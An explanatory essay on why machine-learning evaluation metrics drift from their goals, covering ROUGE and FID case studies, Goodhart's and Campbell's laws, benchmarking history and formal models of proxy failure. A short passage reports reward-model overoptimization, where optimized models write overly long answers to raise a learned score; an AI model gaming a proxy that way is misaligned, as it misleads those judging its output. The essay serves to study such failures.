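# Why evaluation metrics in young machine-learning fields drift away from their goals

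## What does it mean for a metric to drift from its goal?

An evaluation metric is a number that researchers compute from a machine-learning system's output to judge how well the system works. A metric is usually part of a benchmark, which pairs a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school word problems. A system earns a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one, and researchers treat the total as a sign of how well the system reasons about mathematics. Such totals help them decide which changes count as improvements and what to work on next, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues write in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots).

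Researchers in a new field often have no way to measure what they care about, so they settle on a number that is easy to obtain and seems to correlate with it. Years later, the number may still be rising even though the results it once stood for have stopped improving. The same problem appeared earlier in monetary policy, policing and university audits, and its best-known statements come from those fields.

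### A summariser scored by word overlap

A goal is what a field wants its methods to achieve. The makers of a program that shortens news articles want readers to learn from a few sentences what the article reported, with nothing important missing and nothing invented. To compare two such programs, they usually discuss the "quality" of the summaries. Summary quality is a construct, which means that nobody can observe it directly and people have to infer it from indicators such as coherence, readability and coverage of the content.

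Human judges can do the inferring, but slowly. Lin, in *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper behind the field's most popular metric, put the cost of even a simple manual evaluation at over 3,000 hours. That figure was for the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), an evaluation of summarisers that the US standards agency NIST sponsored. Lin's alternative needs a person only once, to write a reference summary. A computer then counts how much of the reference turns up in the program's summary. With one reference, and counting sequences of *n* words, the score is

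$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences that the reference and the summary share}}{\text{number of } n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

Suppose the reference is "police killed the gunman", which contains three two-word sequences. The summaries "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one of them ("the gunman") and score 1/3 on ROUGE-2, although the second reports the opposite event. Lin used this example to introduce ROUGE-L, a variant based on the longest series of matching words in the same order, which gives the two summaries 0.75 and 0.5. Paraphrase is a harder problem, since "Officers shot the attacker dead" would score zero on ROUGE-2 against the same reference. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) gives a similar case, in which a factually correct answer that uses synonyms scores below one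 that matches the reference wording more closely.

ROUGE is a proxy metric, a computable number that people use in place of the goal because they believe the two are correlated. A validation is a study that tests this belief, usually against human judgement or a real task. Lin ran one on the DUC evaluations of 2001 to 2003. For single-document summaries of about 100 words, the data covered 12 systems in 2001, with 149 judged summaries each, and 14 in 2002, with 295 each. Lin computed the correlation between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average scores from human judges, who had marked how much of a human-written summary's content each system covered. Coverage is only one part of quality, so the study could show little about whether ROUGE reflects a summary's readability or the presence of invented content.

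Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be observed directly. A validation provides one piece of evidence about a metric's construct validity, for the systems and judges included in it.

The last term is target, which means a metric that people or training procedures try to raise rather than only watch. The systems in Lin's data came before the 2004 ROUGE package, so few of their makers can have tuned them to it. That changed as ROUGE became the standard metric. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) report in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* that most summarisation papers had used it as the standard for nearly 20 years.

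### Drift, and what the summarisation record shows

A proxy metric drifts from its goal when the link between them weakens over time while scores keep improving. To detect drift, researchers have to measure at least twice how well the metric agrees with the goal, either on older and newer systems or before and after people start optimizing for the metric.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did both. The researchers showed people pairs of summaries and checked how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the one they preferred. It did so about 57% of the time for summaries from their baseline models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from a newer model trained on human preferences. The researchers also generated many candidate summaries for each text and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As they added candidates, the highest score kept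 rising, but human-judged quality rose only briefly before it peaked. Quality peaked later, and at a much higher level, when they selected summaries with a model that predicts human preferences.

Word overlap is an even poorer measure of summaries from more recent systems. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) reports that ROUGE and BLEU, a similar metric from machine translation, correlate weakly or negatively with human judgement on most of its datasets of LLM-written summaries. The paper attributes this to LLMs mostly rewording what they summarise. Patents were an exception, where exact terminology matters and ROUGE-1, which counts single words, still agreed well with the human judges.

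Metrics have not steadily become less reliable, though. Bhandari and colleagues collected summaries of 100 news articles from 25 strong systems. Some systems were extractive, copying sentences out of the article, and others were abstractive, writing new ones. Crowd workers marked which facts from the reference appeared in each summary. ROUGE-2 was the best metric overall. MoverScore and JS-2, which had performed best on data from 2008 and 2009, did badly on the newer systems. Among the extractive systems, their correlation with the human scores was only about 0.1.

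So the metric that nearly everyone had been trying to raise held up, and two with far fewer users failed. Efforts to raise a metric cannot easily explain that. A better explanation is a validation gap, in which people judge new methods by a metric that was validated on older, different ones. The definition of drift describes a symptom and leaves the cause open. It also matters which stand-in for the goal a study uses. Workers who check a summary for facts from a reference are doing roughly what ROUGE does, whereas people choosing the summary they prefer can judge it on anything. This may explain part of the gap between the two 2020 results.

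### Four things that look like drift

A metric can be wrong from the start. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats specifying a metric close to the goal as a separate problem from what happens once people use it. A metric that was wrong from the start agrees poorly with human judgement in its first validation and equally poorly in later ones. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an old flaw may stay harmless for years. ROUGE never gave credit for synonyms, but this mattered little while most systems copied their sentences from the source.

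A noisy metric is right on average but unreliable in any single test. Its rankings change when researchers repeat the test, but become more stable as the number of items grows. If a system answers 80% of 100 items correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so a three-point lead over a rival is little evidence that the system is better. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.4 points. Adding items doesn't fix a metric that has drifted, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Readers often cannot tell how noisy a result is, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

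A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates methods. The top systems differ by less than the margin of error, although a harder test still separates them. Drift differs from saturation because a drifted metric can still separate systems by wide margins while ranking them in the wrong order.

Test-set overfitting is a gain on one particular set of test items that disappears on fresh items of the same kind. Leaked items have the same effect, because a model can repeat answers from memory if the questions were in its training data. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which raises the risk of leakage. In both cases, the score drops when somebody writes new items and keeps the scoring rule. Under pure drift, the score holds up on new items, but human judges disagree with it.

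All of these can happen to the same benchmark at once, which is one reason why people confuse them.

### What makes a field young

A field is "young" here if it meets four conditions, and it can meet them for decades. The first is that it lacks ground truth, meaning a correct answer against which anyone can check an output. Anyone can check whether a chess program won, but an article has many good summaries, and two of them may share few words.

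The goal itself can also be unsettled. *LLM-ReSum* and similar studies rely on human judgement, but people disagree about what the judges should assess. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues that when annotators simply pick the summary they prefer, they may confuse fluent writing with informative writing, which favours LLMs. It also points out that human writers often add outside facts deliberately to give context, so counting every such addition as an error puts them at a disadvantage. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (Dai, Karimi and Fang, 2024) argues that evaluation should start from what the summary is for. Goals are also disputed outside summarisation. Of the LLM benchmarks in the 2025 review that define what they measure, 47.8% use a contested definition.

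Young fields also have few validation studies. *FFCI* (2020) found an 11-year gap between the older collections of human-judged summaries and the next ones. Machine translation researchers, by comparison, have tested their metrics in a yearly exercise since 2006. Dai and colleagues note that researchers have tested summarisation metrics mainly on news. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the LLM benchmark papers they reviewed offered at least some evidence of construct validity.

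Slow validation matters more because summarization methods change quickly. *SummEval* (2020) gathered 44 sets of model outputs from papers published between 2017 and 2019. Many of the metrics then in use came from the older DUC evaluations and their successor, the Text Analysis Conference, whose systems produced weaker summaries than those of the newer systems being tested.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

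Around 1970, the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart and a colleague estimated how the amount of money people hold depends on incomes and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used this work as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971 and using interest rates instead. In 1972 and 1973, broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that such equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and that the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever measure of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

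He made a joke of it in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the papers the next year, lists this one as the first reference to Goodhart's law; a reprint appeared as Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In a first-person account, reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he quotes the wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse", he had written, "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls the line a throwaway, resting on limited observation and no deeper analysis. (In the 1997 memoir he quotes himself without the "tend to".)

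In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more weight a social statistic carries in public decisions, the more pressure people are under to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Earlier versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell arguably has precedence. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could leave complaints unrecorded, or offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to many unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar may not have committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal, and he limited the claim to the United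 States, at least at first.

Most people quote the version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from her discussion of the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, places the sentence in a passage about examinations. Strathern was adapting Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students as more of them expect to get one.

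The three statements make different claims, though people treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities that fails after a controller comes to rely on it. It doesn't require cheating, and it implies damage only to the forecast. In Campbell's law, the activity gets worse along with the number, as when a guilty burglar goes home early, and both effects grow with the weight people put on the indicator. Strathern's statement covers any measure, without qualification. Her example is closer to saturation than to corruption, because a degree class that nearly everyone gets may be awarded honestly and still give an employer no information.

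The choice of wording matters in practice for machine-learning metrics. Goodhart's wording leads a researcher to check whether scores still predict human judgement. Campbell's gives a reason to also check whether chasing the score has made the systems worse. Strathern's, taken literally, is false in at least one case. ROUGE-2 had been the field's main target for well over a decade, yet it still ranked news summarisers better than any other metric that Bhandari and colleagues tried.

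## How does a convenient stand-in become a field's target?

Summarisation researchers spent most of two decades trying to raise ROUGE scores, though nobody decided that they should. The metric became the standard through a series of choices that each made sense at the time.

A field usually chooses its first metric for convenience. Manheim's example is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed it as easy for anyone to compute from an existing citation database, and Manheim argues that the available data largely determined the choice. An automatic metric is also fast. A group that has to pay people to read summaries can test only a few ideas a year. With a computed score, it can test an idea in a morning, drop it and try another, so the score ends up guiding hundreds of small decisions that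 no human judge reviews.

The next group to use the score can justify it with a one-line citation of Lin's original validation study. Repeating the study would require new systems, new judges and a budget, and few reviewers would ask for it. But Lin's result is about systems from 2001 to 2003 and may not hold for what the group has just built. Each new paper also makes the metric look better established without adding any evidence that it works.

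Once a metric is widely used, researchers find it hard to abandon because they need to compare their results with earlier ones. Suppose ten earlier systems have published ROUGE scores and a researcher invents a better metric. To compare a new system with those ten on the better metric, the researcher needs the summaries that all ten produced, but some of their makers may have released neither outputs nor code. With ROUGE, the researcher can copy the ten published scores into a table. The field might gain if everyone switched together, but a researcher who switches alone publishes a score that readers cannot compare with earlier results. Translation researchers kept reporting BLEU for much the same reason.

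Eventually reviewers expect a table of benchmark scores. According to Trosten, of the machine-learning group at the Norwegian university UiT, most deep-learning papers present a new method, test it on a few well-known benchmarks, and justify publication by showing that it beats everything published before. Researchers who know this drop low-scoring methods before writing them up. If readers would have preferred one of those methods, the field has little chance of noticing the mistake, because the method was never published.

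### The common task method

In American speech and language research, the push for a shared score came from funders. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech-recognition research, traces it to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories. Pierce chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". Most American research on general speech recognition then stopped.

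Jelinek's group at IBM carried on and answered Pierce by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test material, with scores calculated by computer. Charles Wayne adopted this method in 1986 for a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and made it a competition between research groups. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, had proposed such contests in 1985 as a way to measure the return on a small budget.

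Wayne's first contest, in 1987, had two entrants whose approaches had been argued over for years without any agreement on which was better. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical one, of a type that theory-minded linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system beat the rule-based one narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined.

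In a 2017 essay on the history of data science, the Stanford statistician Donoho lists the ingredients of what became known as the common task method: a public set of training examples with correct answers, a group of enrolled competitors, and a referee who automatically scores each entry on test data hidden from the competitors. The method was new to much of the field. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s. The report of a 1988 *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* complains that even groups that tried to evaluate their own systems often could compare them only with earlier versions.

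At first, many researchers said the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten. Before long, people who had objected to two tests a year were testing their own systems every hour. The funders had wanted the tests as a check on progress, but researchers were now using them to guide their work.

Liberman credits the method with giving newcomers a well-defined problem and the data to work on it, and with showing steady gains that justified decades of funding before anyone had a product to sell. DARPA later used it for text retrieval, summarisation, machine translation and other problems.

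Speech recognition has something close to ground truth, because a person can write down what the speaker said. Koch and Peterson note that everyone knew word accuracy was crude, since it ignored meaning and treated a trivial word like an important one. Still, a transcript with very few wrong words is nearly always good. Summarisation has no comparable ground truth, so when it adopted the contest format, with its leaderboard and scoring, the scores could only measure resemblance to one person's summary. In *Automatic language and information processing*, Sparck Jones (2001) was already pointing out that the DARPA evaluations rested on very strong assumptions.

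### Did benchmarking create a monoculture?

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking changed what AI researchers count as progress. Scientists in most fields judge a contribution slowly and on several criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity, explanatory power and cost. AI researchers who relied on benchmarks kept accuracy and neglected the other criteria. Early machine-learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced those plots. Over time, a state-of-the-art score replaced theoretical novelty as a necessary but not sufficient condition for acceptance at the major conferences.

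Koch and Peterson argue that this produced a monoculture. They interviewed 45 people from across the field's history and counted keywords in 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. Until about 2012, several families of methods had taken turns being popular. That year a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. From 2013, publications on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) grew explosively, while publications on the other methods stayed flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson argue that when reviewers reward the top score, the safest career move is to take the current winner and improve it slightly. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, adds a feedback loop. Large neural networks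 are so opaque that reviewers struggle to judge them by anything except their scores, which makes the scores even more important.

The counts show concentration, but not that it was a mistake. Researchers would also have moved to deep learning if it were simply the best approach, and Koch and Peterson concede that the field's most dramatic progress came largely from accepting narrow, outside evaluation. They also give hardware and industry money a large share of the responsibility.

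Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, makes a stronger case for shared scores. He attributes the speed of recent progress to machine learning's combination of three practices, which are sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun immediately, and holding open challenges with a numerical score. He argues that progress stalls if any one of them is missing. Researchers need the challenge to give them a defined common task. They also need shared code, because otherwise, as in the million-dollar Netflix contest on predicting film ratings, competitors see who won but can't build on the winning method. Donoho also warns that a set of random tweaks can win a close contest, and he relies on the wider community to detect this by rerunning the winner's code. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* also defends benchmarks, but with more surprise, calling them "the mistake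 that made machine learning".

One of Donoho's arguments supports his opponents, though. He believes that other architectures, easier to explain and needing much less compute to run, could have matched AlexNet's result in 2012, and that the same wave of investment might then have gone to them. If he is right, shared scores do drive progress, but a single contest can decide which line of work advances over the next decade. The two accounts are compatible, because Koch and Peterson mainly describe the field's direction and Donoho its speed.

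### Why nobody has to cheat

Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that most of the harm from benchmarking comes from normal practices that each researcher could defend. Some people do bend the results, however. Branford and Kraft cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said the published results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit".

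Economists have a standard model of how this happens. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A stripped-down version with two tasks shows the effect. Suppose a researcher has 10 hours a week to improve a summariser and spends *s* hours raising its ROUGE score and *r* hours reading its output for invented facts. The researcher's satisfaction is

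$$(1+p)\ln s + \ln r, \qquad s + r = 10,$$

where *p* is the extra reward that reviewers and employers attach to the score. The logarithms mean that each further hour on a task brings less than the one before. The best split gives the score

$$s = 10\,\frac{1+p}{2+p}$$

hours. With no extra reward (*p* = 0), the researcher spends five hours on each task. With *p* = 3, the score gets eight hours and the reading gets two. Now suppose that the real quality of the summaries depends on both kinds of work, as √(*sr*). Work on the score has gone up from 5 hours to 8, while quality has gone down from 5 to 4. The researcher has been honest throughout and has worked just as hard.

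The loss depends on the total hours staying fixed. If the reward also attracts more work, in the same 80:20 split, quality is 0.4 times the total hours, so it returns to its old level at 12.5 hours and rises above it after that. Donoho differs from Koch and Peterson on roughly this point. A public leaderboard can attract so many contributors that the goal benefits even though each of them neglects part of it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, employers may do better to reward the measurable one weakly or pay a flat wage. One of their examples was schoolteachers paid by their pupils' test scores.

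The researcher in this example still knows that ROUGE and quality are different things. But people can lose sight of the difference, a mistake management researchers call surrogation. For example, a manager whose strategy is to please customers might start to treat the customer survey score as the strategy itself. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found experimentally that paying people according to a single measure made surrogation worse, and paying them according to several measures of the same strategy reduced it. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they report a higher ROUGE score and conclude that the summaries are better.

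A field can drift even if nobody responds to incentives. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed this with a simulation in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016). Their model has 100 laboratories that test mostly false hypotheses and publish mainly positive results. A laboratory that puts more effort into each study gets fewer false positives but completes fewer studies. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a laboratory with many publications founds a new one. The new laboratory inherits its founder's methods with small random changes, so no laboratory ever chooses to be careless.

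Effort collapsed anyway, because careless laboratories published more and so left more descendants. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it. Under the model's formula, if one hypothesis in ten is true and each laboratory detects 80% of true effects, 1,000 hypotheses produce 80 true positives. At the starting level of effort, 5% of false hypotheses also yield a positive result, which adds 45 false positives and makes 36% of the positive findings wrong. At the lowest level of effort, the false-positive rate is 67%, which adds about 600 false positives and makes 88% of the positive findings wrong.

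A simulation can show that selection is enough to produce this result, but not that it did so in any real field. Smaldino and McElreath offered some indirect evidence from reviews published between 1960 and 2011. These put the average chance of detecting a small effect in the social and behavioural sciences at about 24%, with no sign of improvement despite decades of advice to use larger samples. Bean and colleagues describe a similar process in machine learning, where the techniques that survive as people try to improve on a popular benchmark are the ones that suit it, even when every developer acts in good faith.

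### When does a proxy fail?

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose that one mechanism explains all these cases and many others. The dead rats come from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for each dead rat and some residents began breeding rats. In each case, they identify a regulator with a goal, agents whom the regulator rewards or selects, and a proxy that determines who gets the reward. If the proxy is imperfect and agents can raise it without advancing the goal, the proxy comes under pressure to become a worse measure of it. The failure is often only partial. The regulator can also adopt a new proxy, and the agents then adapt to that one, a cycle they call the proxy treadmill.

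In machine learning, the regulators are reviewers, funders and customers, and the agents are research groups or the methods themselves. The conditions are easy to meet, since *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors. The paper also explains why the proxy will be imperfect. Journal editors would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept it, but that information doesn't exist yet. Similarly, a test can contain only a limited number of questions.

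One of the roughly twenty commentaries published with the article objected that mental rules of thumb also rely on proxies, yet successful ones don't fail in this way, because the person who uses the rule and the person who wants the result have the same aim. This objection usefully narrows the article's argument. A researcher who privately uses ROUGE to find bugs in a summariser has no reason to fool anyone, but the same score becomes a target when it goes into a results table.

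Another commentary also challenged the biological examples, arguing that runaway sexual selection and the competition among newborn marsupials are not failures at all, which weakens the claim that one mechanism covers everything from ecology to economics. A third rejected the reading of Hanoi, arguing that the bounty was part of a colonial system of exploitation and that better counting would not have fixed the problem. Higgins, Gillett and Ross (2024), writing about psychology, argued that making a proxy easier to read can make it less faithful to what it stands for. This applies directly to benchmarks, because a leaderboard with one number per system is about as easy to read as a measurement can be.

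### What new benchmarks check before they become targets

All this would matter less if researchers tested metrics thoroughly before they spread. The review by Bean and colleagues is the best available evidence of how often they do. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, mostly published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 and a language model to 522, from which human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the individual percentages are approximate.

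Most papers (78.2%) define what they set out to measure, but nearly a hundred don't. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% rely entirely on readily available data. Exact matching against a stored answer contributes to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks.

A little over half of the papers give some evidence of construct validity, but that count is generous because the reviewers accepted a reasoned argument as well as a test. Fewer papers make comparisons that could show a benchmark to be wrong. Only 35.2% compare results with other benchmarks of the same ability, 32.4% with human performance, and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. These papers introduce the benchmarks, so their authors have the most reason to defend them. The review did not cover the far more numerous papers that adopt a benchmark later and cite the original.

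The review by Bean and colleagues makes eight recommendations to benchmark designers. Designers should define the phenomenon and measure nothing else, which includes checking that models don't fail merely because of a strict answer format. They should choose items that represent the whole task, and report what they reused from older datasets and the drawbacks of doing so. They should hold some items back in case others leak, use statistics when comparing models, and study the models' errors. Finally, they should justify the claim that the benchmark measures what its name suggests. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but its makers also presented it as a probe of reasoning. Bean and colleagues ask the makers to support that broader claim by explaining how solving such problems relates to logical reasoning in general.

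## What happens mathematically when a field selects on an imperfect measure?

Suppose a benchmark follows every recommendation that Bean and colleagues make, and its scores are right on average. If researchers use those scores to choose between methods, the winners will still tend to be worse than they look. To see why, write the metric as the goal plus an error:

$$M = G + E$$

Here *G* is how good a method really is, and *E* is everything else that affects its score. A summariser can have a positive *E* on ROUGE because its phrasing happens to resemble the reference writers'. Testing it on more articles would not remove this advantage, because its phrasing would resemble those references too.

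A method with a high score usually owes it partly to *G* and partly to *E*. If the two are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), and the errors average zero, then the expected goal value of a method with score *m* is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \bar{G} + (m - \bar{G})\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the average over all methods and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the goal and the error. When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A method 4 units above average on the metric is then, on average, only 2 units above average on the goal. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, the fraction is 0.8 and the same method is 3.2 units above average.

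The gap grows as researchers try more methods. If both variances are 1, the best of 10 random methods will on average be about 2.2 units above the mean on the metric and 1.1 above it on the goal. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. The gap has doubled, but so has the real improvement, so the extra testing was still worthwhile. With this kind of error, the winner is on average worse than its score suggests but still better than the methods it beat.

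Manheim and Garrabrant sort proxy failures into four mechanisms. They call this one regressional and say that no inexact metric can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls it the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Both claims are right, because a researcher who knows the variances can forecast 2 units instead of 4, but the correction doesn't make the chosen method any better.

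### When a few errors are very large

This fairly reassuring result depends on the errors being normal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, *M* = *G* + *E*, and finds only a very weak effect for normal errors. The result changes if the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors far more common than under a normal distribution. If the error's tail is thicker than the goal's, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

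This can happen in a simpler case, where the distributions are normal as before but one method in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring script that adds 20 units to its score. A method that scores 4 units above average is still, on average, 2 units above average on the goal. A method that scores 20 units above average has almost certainly triggered the bug, and its expected goal value is only average. Someone who tests 10,000 methods and publishes the top scorer will almost certainly publish a buggy result, and that method is probably worse on the goal than one that scored 5 units above average.

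In this example, more testing makes it more likely that somebody will run into the bug, even though nobody has tried to exploit it. A researcher who sees a record far above all earlier scores should therefore check the scoring for faults before trying to explain why the method works.

### Comparing only the best systems

Selection also affects validation studies. A metric's scores can match human judgments well across a wide range of systems but poorly among the best ones, even if the metric hasn't changed.

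Imagine plotting each system's goal value against its metric score and drawing the best straight line through the points. If the correlation is *r*, the line accounts for a share *r*² of the variance in the goal, and scatter around the line accounts for the remaining 1 − *r*². Now drop the systems with low metric scores, so that the standard deviation of the remaining scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size. The line and the scatter stay as they were, provided that the relationship is straight and the scatter even. But the variance that the line accounts for shrinks by a factor of *u*², which gives the range-restriction formula:

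$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With *r* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.3, the correlation is 0.24 / √0.4176, or about 0.37. The metric accounted for 64% of the variance in quality before selection and accounts for 14% after it. If scores are normally distributed, keeping the top tenth of systems reduces the spread to about 41% of its original size and the correlation to 0.48. Keeping the top hundredth reduces the spread to about 31%, close to the 30% assumed above. In a real field, the spread may also narrow because everyone builds on the same winning method, as translation researchers have seen among their leading systems.

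A fall in correlation among top systems is therefore weak evidence of drift on its own. If range restriction alone caused the fall, an extra point on the metric still predicts the same gain in quality as before, on average. Researchers can distinguish drift from range restriction by checking whether the slope has flattened or the scatter around the line has grown. Range restriction may also have contributed to the poor results of MoverScore and JS-2 in the study by Bhandari and colleagues, who tested them on 25 strong summarisers. Whatever the cause, somebody choosing between the leading systems can no longer rely on the metric to identify the better one.

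### Extremal, causal and adversarial failure

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "extremal failure" for cases where selection pushes systems into a range where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The relationship can also be an approximation, such as a straight line fitted to a gentle curve, that was close enough for ordinary cases.

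Length causes this problem for metrics learned from human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two summaries a person would prefer, and then had people make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. This bias may do little harm among ordinary summaries, where a longer one often covers more, but it matters more once developers start optimizing for the reward model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention seeing optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

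Causal failure happens when a metric correlates with the goal without causing it. Suppose informative answers are usually long because their writers have more to say. Length then predicts quality, but even a little padding does nothing for the reader. In the extremal case, by contrast, the first extra sentences do improve the answer. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, the scores on one test become less informative about the other.

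Adversarial failure involves a second party with a different goal. If the judges behind a leaderboard tend to favour long answers, a company that charges by the word can raise both its income and its rank by making its systems wordy. Customers who choose from the top of the leaderboard then pay for unnecessary words. Manheim and Garrabrant put Campbell's law in this group, along with bounties like the one on rats in Hanoi, where the authority's own reward gives people the motive.

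The four mechanisms often occur together, but they arise at different stages of a metric's use. Ranking finished systems is enough to produce regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure occurs only when somebody changes a system to raise its score, so it becomes a risk when developers start using the metric during development.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Researchers who build image generators have a well-studied example of causal failure in their main metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). No single correct picture exists to compare a generated one with, so FID compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. A computer passes every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of the ImageNet dataset, and records 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer. It then summarises each set by the mean *μ* and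 covariance *Σ* of those numbers and calculates

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where *r* stands for real, *g* for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. If each image gave only one number, the formula would reduce to

$$(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

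so real images with mean 10 and standard deviation 3 and generated ones with mean 12 and standard deviation 2 would be 4 + 1 = 5 apart. Only means and spreads count. If half the generated images had the value 7 and the other half 13, they would also have mean 10 and standard deviation 3. Their distance from the real images would be zero, even if the real values formed a smooth bell curve around 10.

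Early studies found that FID agreed reasonably well with people's judgements of realism. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated why the two sometimes disagreed. The 2,048 numbers are only one simple step away from the network's category predictions, and ImageNet has no category for a person or a face. When the researchers mapped which parts of generated portraits most influenced FID, they found mostly areas outside the face, with objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

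They then tried to lower FID without improving any images. They left an existing generator, StyleGAN2, unchanged and selected 50,000 of its images so that their most likely ImageNet categories occurred as often as in the real set. This reduced FID by about 10% across five datasets. Next they generated 250,000 candidates and optimized the probability of drawing each one to minimize FID. FID fell by 42% to 72%. For portraits, it fell from 5.30 to 1.78.

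The researchers saw no clear difference in the pictures, although an improvement that large should be obvious. Images with high and low probabilities of selection contained visible faults about equally often. The distance fell by only 4% to 11% when the researchers recalculated it with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A generator that imitates photographs well will tend to reproduce their seat belts too, so category frequencies normally correlate with quality. But matching the frequencies directly lowers FID without changing the faces.

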